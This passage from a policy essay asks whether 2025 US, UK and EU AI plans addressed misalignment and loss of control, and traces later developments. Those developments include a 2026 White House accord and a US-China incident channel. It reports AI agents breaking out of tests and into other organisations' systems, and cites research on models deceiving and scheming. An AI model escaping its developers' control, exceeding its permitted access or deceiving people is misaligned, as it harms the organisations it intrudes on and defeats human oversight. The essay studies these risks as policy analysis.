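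Some of the plan's proposals also came from outside government. In *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, Chris MacKenzie of ARI listed the group's proposals that had made it into the plan. They include biosecurity, research on interpretability and control, and evaluating models for national security risks, which are three of the subjects the plan shares with the memorandum. Specialists outside government make similar proposals to whoever is in office, so two administrations can end up with similar texts without the second copying the first.

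A year later, in the Cognitive Revolution interview, Ball called the plan an exercise in "strange hermeneutics" (hermeneutics is the study of how to interpret texts). He had written it for officials in the Washington of 2025 and for the same officials later, when they would be "30% more AGI pilled", meaning more convinced that AI would soon rival human abilities. He hoped they would then reread the plan and understand it differently. Ball himself had expected models with "scary cyber capabilities" by late 2025 or early 2026, and models with dangerous biological capabilities soon after.

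This is the best evidence that someone who wrote the plan took large-scale harm seriously. It also helps explain the tentative wording of the warning on page 22. If Ball is right about his own motives, he toned the warning down for readers who weren't ready for it.

There are reasons to be careful with his account. He gave it after the cyber capabilities had arrived, when he was about to join OpenAI to work on frontier policy. He says he had made the predictions in public beforehand, which would be easy to check. He also spoke for himself and not for the three men who signed the plan. The dangers he says he foresaw, hacking and biology, are the ones the plan kept from Biden's list, so his account doesn't explain what happened to autonomy.

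He judged the plan to be 30% to 40% complete, which he thought was good for eleven months. The successes in the show notes are in nuclear energy, power grid connections and military adoption of AI, and none comes from the risk passages.

### Shared convictions or ordinary caution

Former Biden officials seem to have said little in public about how much of their memorandum the plan repeats. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, wrote about NSPM-11 for the Council on Foreign Relations and read it as a directive about trust. So the evidence for a bipartisan conviction comes mainly from the texts and from Ball.

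There is a respectable case that people who shared a worry kept the work going under a president who ridiculed it. The White House renamed the AI Safety Institute instead of closing it, and by May 2026 it had extended pre-release testing to more companies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about catastrophic risk, concluded in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* that the proposals were "far superior to the rhetoric".

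A sceptic would say that a government can do all of this without holding any particular view of AI. States have watched for nerve agents and guarded industrial secrets for generations, and any security official who hears that a chatbot might help someone build a bomb will want it checked. A president who calls warnings about AI a hoax can approve that check without contradicting himself. On this view, the overlap is evidence only that both administrations worried about weapons, which was already clear.

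One way to choose between these explanations is to look at the two items that an ordinary security ministry would not obviously want. The test for system autonomy makes sense only to someone who thinks the model itself may become a threat, and it had been dropped by the summer of 2025. Interpretability research also makes more sense to someone with that worry, and it grew. But the White House defended it as a way to get more use out of AI in defence, which is reason enough for an army to want it.

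The evidence slightly favours the sceptics. The weapons tests show that the government accepts AI could help someone kill a great many people. That is a belief in catastrophic risk, though most governments would hold it. The tests don't show that the White House shares the other concern in Biden's memorandum, that AI systems could do harm by themselves.

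## Whether the plans mention AI escaping human control

Biden's 2024 memorandum acknowledged that AI systems could do harm without anyone asking them to. None of the three 2025 plans names that danger, and neither "misalignment" nor "loss of control" appears in any of them. A plan could still describe the danger in other words, as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration did with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", so the closest passages in each plan are worth examining.

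### The nearest passages

In the table, the generous reader assumes that the authors had the danger in mind but avoided naming it directly, while the strict reader counts only what their words must mean.

| Passage | Generous reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|
| US: monitor for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI" | A system with aims of its own is just the kind of risk nobody foresees | Any new problem with AI would qualify, including forged videos |
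| US: research on "AI control systems" | The research would help people restrain a system that resists them | It would make military AI more dependable |
| US: preparing in case "systems fail" | A system can fail by pursuing the wrong aim | Machines break down, and emergency planners prepare for that |
| US: "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems | The White House accepts that an AI system can behave maliciously | The malice is the foreign developer's |
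| UK: agents that "reason, plan and act" | Clifford sees that AI will soon act without a person approving each step | He is describing a product |
| UK: the influence of those who decide AI's "approach to safety" | Someone could get safety badly wrong | Someone abroad could make the decisions |
| EU: AGI "matching human capabilities" | The Commission expects systems that people would struggle to supervise | It wants Europe to build them |
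| EU: AI "aligned with EU values" | AI should do what people intend | AI should comply with EU law |

The fourth row contains the only passage in the American plan where the White House calls an AI system's behaviour malicious. It wants CAISI to look for such behaviour in foreign systems that run American infrastructure. A backdoor is something a developer builds in, so "other malicious behavior" most naturally means other kinds of sabotage by the developer. The phrase could reasonably be read to include behaviour the developer didn't intend, because testers who catch a Chinese model deceiving its users can't easily tell whether its developers trained it to deceive or the deception emerged without their intent. The test would therefore catch both.

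In its 2025 plan, the White House ordered tests for malicious behaviour only on adversaries' models. In 2024, Biden had told testers to check whether any frontier model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". The 2025 plan omits the possibility that an American model might be capable of this.

The White House plan uses "align" and related words to describe Chinese models' agreement with Communist Party talking points, training that matches employers' needs, and allies who copy American export controls, but never to describe an AI system that does what its users want. It doesn't mention AI agents.

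In the UK government's plan, Clifford comes closer to mentioning AI escaping human control. He writes that today's chatbots are only "an early glimpse", and that whoever decides how AI systems operate and what values they reflect will have huge influence over people's lives. He also wants Britain to influence "future AI's values, safety and governance". On a generous reading, this implies that an AI's values could turn out badly.

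Clifford assumes that somebody decides what an AI system values and that the system then complies. He fears "seeing these decisions made entirely outside our borders". That passage doesn't cover misalignment, in which the system fails to comply. Recommendation 23 comes closer, since the "foundational safety" research that Clifford wants AISI to expand includes work on making systems comply.

In its plan, the European Commission credits the EU's single set of safety rules, including the AI Act, with making AI "aligned with EU values", and presents those rules as an advantage for business. Engineers use "alignment" in a different sense, and a law can require their kind of alignment without achieving it. The Commission uses the words "autonomy" and "control" elsewhere in the plan, but it mostly means Europe's own autonomy and the control held by foreign owners of data centres. The best defence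 of the plan on this point is that it refers to the AI Act, which includes the Bletchley clause on control in a recital.

In 2025, all three governments worried about losing control of AI to other people. In the US plan the concern was China, in the UK plan it was the countries where the leading AI companies are based, and in the EU plan it was the companies that own cloud infrastructure.

### Why the authors might have left it out

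It is hard to believe that the British government doubted the risk. Six weeks after Clifford's plan came out, Kyle wrote to a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves". The Commission is also unlikely to have dismissed the danger, since the AI Act's recitals describe it and the Commission was about to publish a Code of Practice on it.

Doubt is more plausible in Washington, where Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". But he didn't write the plan, and his government included people who disagreed. Paul Christiano was head of safety at CAISI, the American testing centre, from 2024 to 2026, under both presidents, and still advises it. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of an AI takeover at about a coin flip if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. According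 to the introduction to the lectures, he thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Christiano speaks for himself, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Still, he was the centre's head of safety when the White House put it in charge of evaluating frontier models.

The subject may instead have been left to other documents. This explains the European case well, since the AI Act and its Code deal with dangerous models. It also explains most of the British case, since ministers promised on the day Clifford's plan appeared to consult on a law on frontier AI.

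The US plan repeats the tests for weapons and cyberattacks in Biden's memorandum and drops only "system autonomy." The drafters could in theory have left autonomy to the memorandum, which was still in force, but that wouldn't explain why they repeated the other tests.

A third possibility is that "misalignment" and "safety" had become politically awkward words. The American plan uses "safety" once, in the phrase "safety-critical", and a month earlier the commerce secretary had removed the word from the name of the testing institute. The plan does use "interpretability" and "control", which come from the same field of research and usually appear there alongside "safety" and "alignment".

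Commentators on the right seem to have felt the same awkwardness. Five days after the plan came out, the American Enterprise Institute criticised its steps on interpretability as "modest given the potential risks" and lacking the urgency the problem needed. Its article mentioned research that had caught language models in "deception and scheming", but added that this came "not from AI doomers, but from researchers supporting responsible progress", which suggests it was written for readers who distrust the subject.

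However, DARPA used the terms "misalignment" and "rogue behavior" in its June 2026 guide for AI Forge applicants, under the same president, so the words can't have been forbidden. Perhaps words that were harmless in a technical guide for universities would have caused trouble in a document with the president's name on it. That guess is reasonable, but it shouldn't count for too much because it would fit almost any pattern of word use.

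Finally, the authors may have found the evidence too weak. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The evidence at that time came from experiments, and there was no known case of an AI agent escaping from its developer and attacking a stranger. Besides the findings on deception, the American Enterprise Institute cited a warning by researchers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that people might be losing the ability to understand advanced models, because models trained for results might stop reasoning in a form that people could follow.

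Thin evidence may partly explain why the White House plan doesn't warn about loss of control, but it can't be the only reason, because the White House accepted thin evidence elsewhere. On page 23, it warned that AI "could create new pathways" for people who want to make pathogens, when the best support for that was a set of written tests. By the same standard, it could have included a similarly tentative warning about loss of control.

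Better evidence about loss of control has since emerged. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). If official texts left out loss of control for lack of evidence, it should have started appearing in them.

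### London and Brussels after the incidents

In Britain, Clifford wrote as if people would certainly control AI and the only open question was which people. Kanishka Narayan then spoke of "loss-of-control" risks in October 2026. In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, insisted on human control of AI, treating it as something that governments would have to secure.

Evidence played a part, since both statements followed the incidents and Burnham quoted a warning from AISI's directors. But Kyle had said much the same in a letter and in the Commons in February 2025. The incidents seem to have changed how prominently ministers talked about the danger more than whether they believed in it.

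The Commission had less to change, because its Code of Practice had listed loss of control among four risks since July 2025, three months after the plan. Its politicians have been slower to use the term. When Henna Virkkunen discussed the incidents in the autumn, her examples of future harm all involved malicious people, though she also said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, which is a fair description of losing control of them. The Code is still the Commission's plainest statement on the subject.

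### The White House accord

The American change is more surprising because it happened in a document that Trump signed. It started with his Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which set up voluntary government reviews of some frontier models before release. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes the order's purposes, which include hardening computer systems "against external threats" and protecting American inventions from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The dangers in these purposes come from outside, as they do in the plan.

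On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with a separate page of signatures. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft came to the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. CAISI had announced a testing agreement with Microsoft in May.

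The signatories say each company should have four layers of checks: internal controls, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the controls should monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models don't hack or get into technical systems "in unintended ways".

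Here "alignment" has the sense engineers give it, or close to it, which it never has in the White House's plan of 14 months earlier. "Unintended" appears too. The two words also appeared together in the Bletchley clause, though that may be a coincidence, since they are the obvious words for the problem. The signatories don't define alignment, and a strict reader could take it to mean that a model follows its company's policies. The clause about hacking makes that reading difficult because it is about the model itself hacking, which had just happened to several of the companies whose executives were present.

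The accord is much clearer than the plan about where the harm comes from, but no clearer about its scale, because the signatories mention neither deaths nor catastrophe. Press accounts of the text quote neither "misalignment" nor "loss of control". The companies must act, but only because they have said they will. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides no common auditor or agreed testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to set standards.

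*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risk, found little in the commitments that went beyond what leading developers had already promised. It suggested that the regular meetings might matter more. Amodei had called on companies to slow the development of frontier models together, and noted that antitrust law might forbid this unless the government issued a narrow waiver. Four of the companies had already been sued for allegedly agreeing to hold back their products. If the accord gives them cover to meet, it could make a joint slowdown easier, a remedy for loss of control that the White House did not consider in its plan. It is doubtful that the accord gives them that cover, though, because the signatories promised only to discuss safety practices.

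The evidence may have changed minds in the White House between June, when the order was about outside threats, and September, when the accord was partly about the models. But alignment is everyday vocabulary at Anthropic and OpenAI, and their executives may have brought the wording with them. Trump went on talking as before. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord shows that by September 2026 the president was willing to sign a text about misaligned AI, but not that he believed in the danger, or what the three signatories of the 2025 plan had believed.

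On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, which made the subject harder to discuss. In the industry, superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people, as The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes. The people most worried about losing control have long used the word for the systems they fear. An American official who now writes about the "risks of SI" could mean those systems or an ordinary chatbot. The order asked for a federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November, and a careful one could restore the distinction.

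The companies have since gone well beyond the language they signed. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control. It also argued, as the accord does not, that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond people's control if it were far beyond their understanding. OpenAI therefore proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, in addition to checks for alignment. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold, and OpenAI thinks the test for the first one should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

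OpenAI has an interest in shared limits because it paused training its best models in September and doesn't want to be the only company to do so. Even so, it described the problem more precisely than any government has.

### The dialogue with China

The White House announced a second set of commitments on 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. According to the official fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and would create a channel for "SI incidents". The fact sheet doesn't name a particular risk or define an incident.

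Unlike Trump, Xi talked about control. He said at the White House that both countries should ensure that AI's development "is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump had written before the summit that super intelligence would be a big topic, but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is."

The channel could be more useful against loss of control than its dull description suggests. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have good reason to think that the American government had attacked them. The channel would let the Americans say quickly that nobody had ordered it. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has said that one aim of the dialogue is to prevent misunderstandings. But an American official can only pass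 on what the company has reported, and no federal rule required companies to report such an escape.

In November, Bessent went further than the fact sheet. Ahead of Trump's trip to China, he said the two sides expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article by the Russian state agency Sputnik, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the same aims in paraphrase. The 2025 plan does not state the aim of keeping people in command so directly. Bessent, a cabinet member, presented it as a goal of American policy in a speech about cooperating with China, the rival to which the plan had attributed most of the danger.

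Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent telling CNBC that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The reported agreement concerns a different way of losing control, in which people end up obeying an AI that needn't have any aims of its own. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under pressure may accept whatever an AI recommends.

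The agreement is weak. VOA reports that no written statement from the summit includes it. It also covers only "major" decisions, so machines could still make smaller ones alone. A spoken understanding with Xi doesn't restore the American rule on keeping people in nuclear decisions either, which presumably lapsed when Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum in June.

On 22 November, two days after the summit's last reported remarks, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared his essay, asked how many more such warnings lawmakers needed, and called for a pause in advanced AI development.

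Trump's language in Shenzhen was milder. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and said that "we have to watch it" and be careful. This is roughly the plan's call for constant vigilance. He has also said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, meaning government control of the industry.
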